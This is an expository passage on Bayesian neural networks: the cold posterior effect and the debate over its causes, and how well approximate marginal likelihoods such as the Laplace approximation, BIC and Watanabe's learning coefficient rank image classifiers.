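SGD and posterior sampling usually reached similar functions in the Oxford experiments, but they differed on a standard image classifier. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled the posterior of ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. They used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object, and gave every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging the predictions of 27 sampled networks gave a test accuracy of about 88.2%, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with a separately tuned version of SGD. When they artificially sharpened the posterior, its predictions improved until they beat the single network's.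 They called this the *cold posterior effect*.

### What the prior predicts before training

They first looked at the prior itself by drawing sets of weights from it, running all the training images through each resulting network, and averaging the predicted class probabilities over the images. Any one network put most of its probability on the same few classes, whatever the photograph showed. Different draws favoured different classes, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform. Using this prior therefore amounts to assuming that nearly all photographs have the same few labels, without assuming which ones.

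A toy model shows how much such an expectation can lower the marginal likelihood. The model ignores the images, and each draw from its prior is a fixed set of ten class probabilities. One prior is a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with parameter 0.01, under which two labels from the same draw agree 92% of the time. The other has parameter 1, which makes all sets of class probabilities equally likely. For 1,000 labels, with 100 from each class, the log marginal likelihood is 33.7 lower under the first prior. If the first 100 labels include 10 from each class, they account for 33.3 of that difference. After all 1,000 labels, both models give each class a probability of almost exactly 1/10.

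If the prior's only fault were that it concentrates on a few classes, it would be like the overly wide prior on a Gaussian mean, which lost marginal likelihood early and then predicted well. The cold posterior effect is more worrying because it concerns predictions made after training on 50,000 images, when any loss recurs with every new image.

### What a temperature does

A posterior with temperature T is

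p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

At T = 1 the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. At T = 1/10 the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, as if the data set contained ten copies of every image. The prior is also raised to the tenth power, which divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. The highest point of the posterior stays in the same place, but more of the probability concentrates around it. As T approaches 0, all of the probability concentrates at the highest point, which is the point that ordinary training with weight decay is meant to find.

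Some researchers apply the temperature to the likelihood alone, which gives a *tempered* posterior. With a Gaussian prior, cold and tempered posteriors form the same family of distributions, because a cold posterior with prior variance s² equals a tempered one with prior variance T·s².

In theory, T = 1 should be best. If the weights come from the prior and the labels from the likelihood, the posterior predictive at T = 1 is the true probability of the next label given the data, and no other forecast has a higher expected log probability. A consistent benefit from a lower temperature therefore means that the prior is wrong, the likelihood is wrong, or the sampler is not drawing from the posterior.

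For ResNet-20, accuracy and test loss both improved markedly once T fell below about 1/10, and even T = 0.0001 beat T = 1. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier work had often cooled the posterior too, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues traced one group's temperature of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, to a bug. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

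### Checking the sampler and the model

The sampler was SGD with momentum plus random noise, which keeps the weights moving through the posterior instead of settling at a peak. It computes gradients from small batches of data and takes finite steps, and both can distort the result. One test for distortion compared the momentum variables with their exact distribution, which is known. For ResNet-20, 2 of 132 groups of variables fell outside their 99% ranges, about as many as expected by chance.

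They also generated data from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. The networks had one to three layers of ten ReLU units and were trained on 100 points. T = 1 was best, and the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that corrects its errors by accepting or rejecting each move. This rules out a basic flaw in the sampler. But a network with tens of units is much easier to sample than ResNet-20, and correct momentum does not prove that a sampler has visited all the important regions of the posterior.

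Other tests addressed narrower worries:

- The batch size made little difference. T below 1 was best at every size from 32 to 256.
- More samples would not have closed the gap. Extrapolating to an infinite number of networks at T = 1 gave a test loss of 0.341, still worse than the cold posteriors.
- Sampling did not destroy a good starting point that SGD relies on. When they switched back from sampling to SGD, the network regained its usual accuracy.

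That left the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. For every prior variance tested, from 0.001 to 10, predictions were best at temperatures well below 1. Scaling each layer's variance to the number of its inputs, a common rule for choosing starting weights, did not remove the effect either. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as the number of layers or units grew, which fits the earlier finding that depth alone can distort a function prior. In an experiment with smaller training sets, where a prior should matter most, the ordinary posterior coped with scarce data better than SGD did on CIFAR-10 but worse on the film reviews. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the prior was a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one.

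### The defence of vague Gaussian priors

Wilson and Izmailov disagreed that the prior draws revealed a serious fault. A classifier exponentiates its outputs to get probabilities, so a class whose output is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the probability. Wide priors on the weights produce large outputs, so one class dominates. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the problem with a prior variance of 10 and found that a narrower prior gave draws with more evenly spread class probabilities. For two image networks, approximate Bayesian averages had nearly the lowest test loss when the prior standard deviation was between 0.1 and 0.3.

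They also conditioned the prior with variance 10 on sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 training images. The posterior draws quickly lost their preference for one class, much as in the toy model above. They think the prior covariance between outputs for different images matters more, because it still shapes the posterior in large data sets. The architecture largely determines this covariance. As evidence that architecture alone is useful, they cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%.

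This addresses the problem with the prior draws well, but not completely. Making all outputs small spreads the class probabilities evenly, but the network then predicts nearly the same probabilities for every image. Wenzel and colleagues met this problem when they generated their synthetic data. With a standard deviation of 1, almost all labels came from one class, and with 0.05 the labels varied but hardly depended on the inputs. In ResNet-20, their layer-by-layer scaling still gave draws that favoured the same classes for every image, even with biases close to zero.

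The narrower prior doesn't explain the temperature effect either. The standard deviations that Wilson and Izmailov recommend correspond to variances of 0.01 to 0.09, which are within the range where Wenzel and colleagues still found that T below 1 worked best.

### Whether cooling is a Bayesian step

Wilson and Izmailov also argue that every model of real data is misspecified, so they would find it very surprising if T = 1 were the best temperature. They point out that choosing a prior precision by maximising the marginal likelihood, as MacKay did, also uses the data twice, and that most Bayesians accept it. They add that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model whose likelihood is p(y | x, w)^(1/T).

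Wenzel and colleagues replied that the last claim is wrong for classifiers, because the tempered likelihood no longer sums to 1 over the classes. Suppose there are two classes and T = 1/2, and that weights A give the correct label a probability of 0.9 while weights B give it 0.5. Tempering squares these probabilities, so it favours A by a factor of 0.81/0.25, or 3.24. Dividing each tempered likelihood by its sum over the classes, 0.82 for A and 0.5 for B, gives a proper likelihood, which favours A by a factor of only 1.98. The claim holds for regression with Gaussian noise, where the total is the same for all weights. For classifiers, one can restore the total by adding an extra class that takes the missing probability, but they consider it un-Bayesian to give probability to an event that cannot happen.

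*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, shows that posteriors with T below 1 are proper Bayesian posteriors for a different combination of likelihood and prior. In the example, the ratio of 3.24 is the proper likelihood's 1.98 times 0.82/0.5, and the second factor can move into the prior. The new prior depends on the training images but not on their labels, and it gives higher density to weights that classify those images confidently. Cooling then amounts to a belief that the photographs are mostly unambiguous, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10. The thesis also argues that misspecification produces a cold posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, so sharpening the posterior would not help a misspecified model that already fits the data too closely.

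Wilson and Izmailov also suggest that cooling may compensate for having few samples. If the posterior were a standard Gaussian over 10 million weights, the average of ten samples would lie about 1,000 units from the true mean, compared with about 100 units at T = 0.01. However, the example is about averaging weights, while a Bayesian average combines predictions. The extrapolation to infinitely many networks is more direct evidence, and it shows that too few samples can't explain the effect on ResNet-20.

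### Trained weights as a guide to the prior

If the Gaussian shape of the prior causes the cold posterior effect, a better shape should reduce it. To find one, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, examined the weights of networks trained by SGD without weight decay. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them fairly well. In ResNet-20, only the early layers had clearly heavy tails, but weights at neighbouring positions in the convolutional filters were strongly correlated, and these correlations were stronger in later layers.

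They then sampled posteriors under priors with these features. One was a Gaussian prior in which the correlation between two weights of a filter falls off exponentially with distance, from 0.37 for adjacent weights to 0.06 for opposite corners of a 3 × 3 filter.

| Network | Prior that improved predictions | Change in the cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Heavy-tailed (Laplace, Student-t) | Removed or reversed |
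| Convolutional, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Correlated Gaussian, slightly | Largely unchanged |
| ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian, mostly at low temperatures | Somewhat larger |

The result for fully connected networks is the best evidence that a poor prior can cause the cold posterior effect. A better prior considerably improved predictions at T = 1, and temperatures above 1 made them worse, so T = 1 was about right. For ResNet-20, the better prior helped the cold posteriors most, which widened the gap between them and T = 1. Heavy-tailed priors reduced that gap, but only because they made the cold posteriors worse. A smaller cold posterior effect therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model is better.

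A weakness of the method is that the weights SGD reaches depend on the optimiser as well as the data, and Fortuin and colleagues cite work showing that SGD itself can produce heavy tails. As the first section explained, many weight settings compute the same function, and a histogram of trained weights describes only the ones that training found. Fortuin and colleagues also sampled the resulting posteriors, which is a fairer test of a prior than the histograms.

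### Augmented images

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation, the common practice of training image classifiers on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set, which avoids the noise of small batches, and found that they could get nearly the best performance without cooling and that cooling could even hurt it.

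Augmentation makes it unclear how Bayes' rule should count the copies of an image and how it should combine them. If five versions of a photograph count as one data point, a temperature of 1/5 makes them count as five, and one group used this reasoning to justify its temperature. A likelihood that treats the choice of crop as unknown would average the label's probability over the crops and then take the logarithm, but ordinary training averages the logarithms. If two crops give the correct label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5, the logarithm of the average is −0.32 and the average of the logarithms is −0.37.

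Two other groups' results support the conclusion for CIFAR-10. Fortuin and colleagues found that the cold posterior effect almost disappeared without augmentation. When Wenzel and colleagues removed both augmentation and batch normalisation, which makes each image's output depend on the rest of its batch, the test loss was the same at T = 0.02 as at T = 1. Accuracy was still higher at the lower temperature, 87.8% against 87.1%, a difference of about three standard errors.

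But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the film-review classifier used none and still did best at low temperatures. According to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), Nabarro and colleagues showed in 2022 that the effect can persist even when the likelihood handles augmentation in a principled way.

### Curated labels

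Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the cold posterior effect comes from how people build image data sets. Suppose that three people label each photograph independently, and the curators keep it only if all three agree. If each person picks class y with probability p, the probability that all three pick it is p³, which is the likelihood at T = 1/3. The remaining probability belongs to photographs on which the labellers disagreed. The extra class that Wenzel and colleagues dismissed as impossible therefore corresponds to a real event, but the curators have discarded those photographs.

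Under this explanation, a photograph's inclusion in the dataset is evidence about the weights, and the number of labellers determines the temperature. A temperature as low as T = 0.0001 would require a great many labellers. The explanation also concerns only the likelihood, so it does not account for why a heavy-tailed prior removed the effect in fully connected networks.

A related explanation doesn't involve the labellers. In a regression model, the modeller can use the noise variance to state how noisy the targets are. The usual classifier likelihood has no such setting, so the modeller can't use it to state a belief that the labels are almost always right. Adding a temperature makes this possible. At T = 1, the log likelihood penalty for giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 is 0.105. At T = 0.1 it is 1.05, so the posterior moves towards networks that are nearly certain. Kapoor,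 Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, agree with Wilson and Izmailov that tempering can partly correct many kinds of misspecification, so there is no particular reason to expect T = 1 to be best. Arbel and colleagues' more cautious summary of the evidence is that modelling label noise correctly reduces the cold posterior effect but doesn't remove it.

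### When the approximation is too uncertain

The results so far concern the prior and the likelihood, and use samplers that come reasonably close to the posterior. Most practical methods use cruder approximations. *Mean-field variational inference* approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, chosen to minimise the KL divergence from the approximation to the true posterior. It understates the variance of the weights, so it has a reputation for overconfidence. However, *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proved that in Bayesian linear regression its predictions are, on average, too uncertain at the training inputs.

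The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let Σ be the exact posterior covariance of k weights and S the mean-field one. The exact posterior precision is Σ⁻¹ = A + λI, where A comes from the data and λ is the prior precision. The best mean-field variance for each weight is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹, so the trace of Σ⁻¹S is k, the same as the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. Therefore

tr(AS) + λ tr(S) = tr(AΣ) + λ tr(Σ).

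Mean-field inference understates the total weight variance, so tr(S) is at most tr(Σ), and tr(AS) must be at least tr(AΣ). Both tr(AS) and tr(AΣ) are proportional to the average predictive variance at the training inputs.

The excess can be very large when the data vary in only a few directions. Suppose that k weights each have a prior variance of 1, all inputs lie along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and the data provide 99 times as much precision in that direction as the prior does. For an input of length 1, the exact predictive variance, excluding noise, is then 0.01.

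| Number of weights k | Mean-field predictive variance | Temperature that restores 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| 128 | 0.564 | 0.018 |
| 1,024 | 0.912 | 0.011 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field posterior contains almost no information about the direction that the data determine. A temperature of about 1/100 corrects its predictions in that direction but would do harm in others. With two weights, the variance at right angles to the data is 0.020 under mean-field inference and 1 under the exact posterior, so correcting the mean-field variance would take T = 50.

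Odgers and colleagues found this pattern in regression on real data sets, using 500 fixed basis functions. The temperatures that best matched the exact predictions were below 1 for ordinary test points and higher, often above 1, for points unlike the training data. In a first trial with neural networks, a network with layers of 512 units had much wider error bars around the training data than one with layers of 16 units.

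The prior and likelihood in the theory are correct, so a cold posterior effect under mean-field inference is not evidence against either. The result can't explain what Wenzel and colleagues saw, because they didn't use mean-field inference, but it means that the cold posterior effect can have different causes in different methods.

### Four prior families and seven methods

Cheng and colleagues compared the influence of the prior with that of the approximate inference method. They combined Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with seven methods. Two were forms of mean-field variational inference and one was a Laplace approximation. The other four trained a group of networks together, with two methods pushing the networks' weights apart and two pushing their predictions apart. They ran the experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, at temperatures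 from 1 down to 10⁻⁷.

For a given method and data set, the accuracy curves of the four priors mostly overlapped, even though a Cauchy distribution has far heavier tails than a Gaussian. Results differed much more between methods. Mean-field inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and had the weakest results even at its best temperatures. The Laplace approximation did well on test loss but badly on calibration (whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time). The groups of networks often matched or beat SGD. Temperature hardly mattered when the method pushed their weights apart, and mattered slightly when it pushed their predictions apart. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then trying other simple priors.

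This is consistent with the earlier benefit from heavy-tailed priors in fully connected networks. Fortuin and colleagues used a sampler that follows the posterior closely, while Cheng and colleagues note that their supplementary tests with mean-field inference also showed little sensitivity to the prior. Differences between priors may be lost when the posterior is approximated crudely.

The study has other limits. It held the settings of each prior fixed, so it compared the shapes of the distributions but not their widths, although Wilson and Izmailov attribute prior draws that favour one class to a badly chosen width. It left out correlated priors and priors built to match chosen functions, and it included no sampler accurate enough to serve as a reference. The tuning budget was small, and each setting had three runs. The study chose training settings by validation accuracy, which may have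 favoured accuracy over good uncertainty estimates.

It also scored predictions, not marginal likelihoods. Priors that give the same accuracy can have very different marginal likelihoods, as the widening priors on a Gaussian mean did, so the overlapping curves don't show that the choice of prior family is harmless when comparing models by marginal likelihood.

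## Ranking image classifiers by approximate marginal likelihood

Two studies scored image classifiers by marginal likelihood and compared the ranking with test accuracy, using similar networks and the same kind of photographs. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, found that the two rankings agreed closely. Lotfi and colleagues found that the two measures could rank classifiers in opposite orders. Nobody can compute the exact marginal likelihood of such a network, so both groups used the Laplace approximation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

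### The Laplace approximation for large networks

MacKay's formula needs the determinant of A, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. For ResNet-18, a standard classifier with 11 million weights, A has about 10^14 entries.

Immer and colleagues first replace A with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix JᵀLJ + P. J contains the derivative of every network output on every training image with respect to every weight, L contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and P contains the prior precisions. An alternative that takes less computation, the empirical Fisher matrix, uses only the gradient of each image's log likelihood. They then discard most of the matrix's entries. The Kronecker-factored version keeps one block per layer and builds it from two small matrices with eigenvalues a_i and g_j, so a layer with prior precision λ contributes Σ log(a_i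 g_j + λ) to the log determinant. The diagonal version keeps only the diagonal entries. MacKay had expected diagonal approximations to work poorly, but Immer and colleagues found that they often worked well for tuning and ranking networks.

Small changes to this recipe can change the estimate a lot. A common shortcut called damping adds √λ to each of the two small matrices instead of adding λ to their product. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, damping lowered the estimated log marginal likelihood from −0.97 to −4.23 per training image. A model that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10 for every image would score −2.30.

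Every ten passes through the training data, the method takes 100 gradient steps on the prior precisions, one for each layer's weights and one for its biases, to raise the estimated marginal likelihood. This roughly doubles the training time. On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained this way reached a test accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 83.7% for a baseline with cross-validated or published settings. A plain convolutional network reached 80.5%, compared with 77.4% for the baseline.

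For the ranking experiment, they trained about 40 networks per data set, with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110 on the CIFAR data. The rank correlation between the score and test accuracy was 97% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes). On Fashion-MNIST it was 69%, probably because the score was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one. They concluded that to choose between trained models "we only need to choose the model with a higher value".

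Networks of width 2 are much too small for these photographs, so part of the 97% correlation comes from separating clearly bad networks from good ones. The score also omits the Occam factors for the tuned precisions, and a residual network can have about 400 of these. By the reasoning used earlier for MacKay's precisions, each factor should lower the log marginal likelihood by about 3 to 6, so all 400 would lower it by 0.02 to 0.05 per image. That is small compared with the difference of 0.25 per image between the residual and the convolutional network, but it could change the order of two similar networks.

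### The same ranking with a fixed prior

Lotfi and colleagues followed this setup with 25 convolutional and residual networks of different widths and depths, using the Kronecker-factored approximation. They first gave every weight the same fixed prior precision and then tried tuning it. Test accuracy here means the accuracy of predictions averaged over 20 draws from the Laplace posterior. These are the results for CIFAR-100, and those for CIFAR-10 were similar:

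| Prior precision | Prior standard deviation of a weight | Rank correlation of the marginal likelihood with test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Positive |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | Negative |
| 0.001 | 32 | More strongly negative |
| One tuned value for the whole network | Tuned | Positive overall, negative among the plain convolutional networks |
| One tuned value per layer | Tuned | Positive, and higher than with one value |

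Changing the fixed precision had little effect on test accuracy, but it reversed the ranking by marginal likelihood.

The reversal follows from the penalty in the Laplace formula, ½ Σ log(1 + c_i/λ), where c_i is the data's curvature in direction i and λ is the prior precision. Lowering λ from 100 to 0.001 adds nearly ½ log(100,000), or 5.8, to the penalty for every direction in which the curvature is well above 100. Larger networks usually have more of these directions, so at a low enough precision the penalty outweighs any difference in fit, and the ranking mostly orders the networks by size, smallest first. Within these families the larger networks tend to be more accurate, so the correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy is negative.

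Both studies found a positive correlation when they tuned one precision per layer, as Immer and colleagues always did. They disagree about how far to trust a result that depends on this choice. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't determine how many precisions to tune, and that the correlation would break down with too few or too many, such as a separate prior mean and variance for every weight. MacKay's argument about units gives some reason to tune one precision per group of weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting score will predict accuracy.

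### What belongs to the marginal likelihood

Some of the sensitivity to λ would remain even if the marginal likelihood were computed exactly. In the model with one unknown mean, widening the prior lowered the exact marginal likelihood without limit and left the predictions unchanged. A prior standard deviation of 32 on every weight of a deep network implies enormous outputs, so the exact marginal likelihood should also be very low. The positive correlation appeared at a standard deviation of 0.1, within the range that Wilson and Izmailov recommended for image networks. The wide priors look unsuitable but led to nearly the same accuracy, so the earlier disagreement over whether the prior or the score is at fault applies here too.

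The advantage of tuning one precision per layer is harder to attribute to the marginal likelihood itself. In a plain ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the function prior depends on the layers' standard deviations only through their product. For example, standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 in two layers give the same function prior as 1 and 1. A single shared standard deviation can produce any value of this product, so the highest exact marginal likelihood is the same with one tuned precision as with one per layer. Any gain from tuning the layers separately must therefore come from the Laplace approximation, which is computed around one particular setting of the weights, where typical sizes differ between layers. Biases and the shortcuts in residual networks break the exact equivalence, but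 the plain convolutional networks, for which a single tuned precision failed, are close to this case.

### One peak out of many

The Laplace approximation measures the volume around a single peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues show how this can distort the estimated marginal likelihood, using observations drawn from a Gaussian with mean sin(w) and variance 1, where w has a uniform prior between −α and α. The likelihood repeats every 2π, so once the prior covers a few periods, widening it adds good and bad values of w in the same proportion and hardly changes the exact marginal likelihood. But the Laplace estimate includes only one peak, where the prior density is 1/(2α), so the estimate halves whenever α doubles.

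Suppose there are enough data for the peaks to be narrow and separate, with two per period. With α = 10π, the prior covers 20 peaks, and the Laplace estimate of the log marginal likelihood, which counts only one peak, is too low by log 20, or 3.0. With α = 100π there are 200 peaks, and the error is 5.3. Tuning α with this estimate would select a prior just wide enough to reach the nearest peak. In a network the peaks can contain different functions, and averaging over them improves predictions, so such a narrow prior could worsen predictions.

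This error is harder to correct than the one caused by swapping hidden units, which is a fixed number for each architecture. The number of distinct peaks that a wider prior adds is unknown for a real network.

### Curvature estimates that count weights

With an exact A, weights that the data don't determine add almost nothing to the penalty, but this can fail for simplified versions of A. In the earlier example of k weights, the data determine only the direction (1, 1, …, 1), with 99 times the prior's precision, and the exact penalty is ½ log 100 = 2.3 for any k. The diagonal approximation treats the weights as separate, each with a data curvature of 99/k times the prior precision, so its penalty is (k/2) log(1 + 99/k). This penalty grows from 3.9 for 2 weights to 47 for 1,024, although the data determine only one combination of the weights in both cases.

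A diagonal approximation to a network's curvature matrix penalises the network at least as much as the full matrix would, because the determinant of such a matrix is never larger than the product of its diagonal entries. Lotfi and colleagues used a diagonal approximation to compare six architectures, from LeNet with 62,006 weights to VGG19 with 20 million. Their estimate of the marginal likelihood fell as the number of weights rose. It correlated positively with test log likelihood when the networks were trained on few images and negatively when they were trained on many.

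When they computed the conditional marginal likelihood, they also shrank the Laplace posterior before predicting with it, multiplying its covariance by a factor tuned for accuracy, generally between 0.1 and 0.001. A Gaussian that needs so much shrinking to predict well probably also gives the wrong value for the volume that the marginal likelihood depends on.

The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) counts weights outright. It drops every term of the Laplace formula that doesn't grow with the number of data points n, which leaves

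log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (k/2) log n,

where ŵ is the best-fitting setting of the k weights. For ResNet-18 and 50,000 images, the penalty is about 60 million. The true value can't be nearly so low, because the log marginal likelihood is at least the average log likelihood of networks drawn from the prior. If untrained networks were so wrong that they gave the correct label an average log probability of −20, the total would still be only −1 million.

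### Two weights that act as one

The smallest model with a redundant weight shows why the count misleads. Suppose each observation is a slope s plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where s = w₁w₂, both weights have standard normal priors, and the true slope is 0. Take the case where the average of the n observations is exactly 0. Relative to the probability of the data at slope 0, the marginal likelihood is

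∫ p(s) e^(−ns²/2) ds.

The exponential is close to 1 when |s| is much smaller than 1/√n and close to 0 when |s| is much larger. The integral is therefore roughly the prior density near |s| = 1/√n, multiplied by the width of the region, √(2π/n). For a single Gaussian weight the density at zero is finite, and the result shrinks like 1/√n. The density of w₁w₂ is K₀(|s|)/π, which grows like log(1/|s|)/π near zero. At |s| = 1/√n this equals (log n)/(2π), and multiplying by the width gives

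(log n)/√(2πn).

If the average isn't exactly 0, the result changes by a factor that doesn't grow with n. Counting two weights, as BIC does, would give 1/n instead. The integral also has a closed form, which gives the exact values below:

| Observations n | Exact, s = w₁w₂ | Exact, s a single weight | BIC's factor for two weights | Laplace approximation, s = w₁w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |
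| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The model with two weights has a higher marginal likelihood than the model with one, because its prior puts more probability on slopes near 0. A penalty based on the parameter count is much too large, and the Laplace approximation gives no penalty. The posterior peak is at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the term n(w₁w₂)²/2 has no curvature, so the approximation makes the posterior as wide as the prior. The real posterior is shaped like a cross with arms along the two axes, and the arms become thinner as n grows.

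### Watanabe's learning coefficient

The general result comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which covers models where different parameter settings give the same predictions. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives it in a form equivalent to

log p(D) = log p(D | w₀) − κ log n + (m − 1) log log n + terms that do not grow with n.

Here w₀ is a setting of the weights that comes as close as possible to the process behind the data, κ is the *learning coefficient* (Watanabe writes λ), and m is its multiplicity, a whole number. Both κ and m describe how quickly good weight settings become rare, since the prior probability of the settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^κ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε goes to 0. In an ordinary model, where the data eventually determine all k parameters, κ is k/2 and m is 1, which gives BIC.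 Watanabe (2012) explains in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that the learning coefficient replaces half the parameter count. For w₁w₂ with true slope 0, κ is ½ and m is 2, which matches the calculation above. For a product of ten weights, κ is still ½, although half the parameter count is 5, and m is 10.

The learning coefficient κ also affects the expected loss on the next point, which is about κ/n more than the loss of the best weights. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each point after seeing the earlier ones, so this excess loss is roughly the increase in κ log n from n to n + 1. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) notes that the coefficient appears in the leading terms of both the log marginal likelihood and the expected loss. With enough data, if two models fit equally well,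 the one with the smaller κ therefore has a higher marginal likelihood and predicts better. The width of a smooth prior that is positive around the best weights affects only the terms of the log marginal likelihood that don't grow with n.

These results apply to a fixed model and a growing data set. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026) point out in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* that the results can fail when a model has many more weights than data points, as most image classifiers do. In a network with millions of weights, the terms that don't grow with the number of data points may well be the largest.

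### The dispute over the conditional score

Lotfi and colleagues also ranked their networks by the conditional marginal likelihood, the probability of later data after conditioning on earlier data. They trained each network on 80% of the training images, used 5% to choose the factor for shrinking the posterior, and scored the other 15% with 20 posterior draws. This score correlated positively with test accuracy for both high and low prior precisions. The exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident, and recalibrating them improved the correlation. Results were similar when the researchers took draws from a noisy version of SGD instead of the Laplace approximation.

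The first version of the paper hadn't computed the conditional marginal likelihood for the networks. Kirsch read the published code and found that it averaged the draws' predictions separately for each held-out image and then took logarithms, which gives the validation loss of the averaged prediction. The conditional marginal likelihood instead scores all the held-out images jointly under each draw before averaging.

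The authors corrected the code and replied to Kirsch that the bug affected one panel of one figure and that the new results were qualitatively the same. The bug did not affect their exact experiments. They reported that the corrected score predicted test accuracy better than the validation loss did, and that 100 draws gave much the same correlation as 20.

Kirsch agreed that the bug was not a major problem for the paper's conclusions, but disputed the comparison with validation loss. The new plots used the validation loss of a single trained network, without averaging over draws. The averaged validation loss, which the first version had computed by accident, correlated with test accuracy better than the corrected conditional score did. The size of this difference is uncertain, because Kirsch compared plots by eye and some values had shifted between the two versions for unclear reasons. According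 to the paper's later text, the averaged validation loss and the conditional score perform similarly, and both do better than the single network's loss.

Kirsch also noticed that, for the convolutional networks, the corrected scores almost coincided with the single networks' validation losses, and suggested that the estimate might not be capturing the dependence between images. A short calculation supports this. The average of 20 likelihoods lies between 1/20 of the largest and the largest itself, so the estimated log score is at most log 20, or 3.0, below the log score of the best draw. Over 7,500 held-out images, that is a difference of at most 0.0004 per image, or 0.0006 with 100 draws. The estimate is therefore almost exactly the validation score of the best single draw, whether it uses 20 draws or 100. The exact conditional marginal likelihood could be quite different, because the posterior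 would keep being updated on the 7,500 images.

This dispute does not change the evidence about the full marginal likelihood, but it weakens the case for ranking networks by the conditional score, since averaged validation loss is easier to compute and did at least as well.

### Newer estimates of the marginal likelihood

Some work improves the curvature term. The determinant of the Gauss–Newton matrix can be computed from a matrix with one row per image and class instead of one per weight. For CIFAR-10, that matrix has 500,000 rows and takes about a terabyte to store in single precision. *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) introduces MEMDET, an algorithm that computes exact log determinants of closely related matrices within a memory limit, for networks with several million weights. Exact computation matters because small eigenvalues, which are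 easy to estimate badly, have a large effect on a log determinant. It removes the errors of diagonal and Kronecker-factored approximations, but the Laplace approximation still describes only one peak of the posterior. The software library *laplax* (2025) provides Laplace approximations and their marginal likelihood estimates in the JAX programming framework.

Hu and Hodgkinson avoid the large-data assumption by considering models that fit the training data exactly. They build on the *interpolating information criterion*, which Hodgkinson and colleagues introduced in 2023. For linear regression with more weights than data points and a Gaussian prior, we can derive it in a few lines. Without noise, the targets have a Gaussian distribution with covariance τXXᵀ, where X holds the inputs and τ is the prior variance. The negative log marginal likelihood is then, up to a constant,

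‖θ‖²/(2τ) + (n/2) log τ + ½ log det(XXᵀ),

where θ is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The best τ is ‖θ‖²/n. Substituting it and multiplying by 2/n gives

2 log ‖θ‖ − log n + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ),

again up to a constant, which is the published criterion. The number of weights doesn't appear. Adding weights helps if it allows a shorter solution and hurts if it increases the determinant by more. Hu and Hodgkinson extend the formula to other penalties on the weights and test it on linear models with random features and polynomials, which are much simpler than an image classifier.

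Sampling methods estimate the posterior volume directly. Averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior is impractical for a large network, because almost no draw fits the data. Better methods move gradually from the prior to the posterior, but Lotfi and colleagues noted in 2022 that these typically need gradients over the full data set and that nobody had applied them successfully to models with millions of weights. *Functional Estimation of the Marginal Likelihood* (2026) combines estimates at several hyperparameter values into a smooth curve, whose gradients and maxima can be found. The method is not specific to neural networks.

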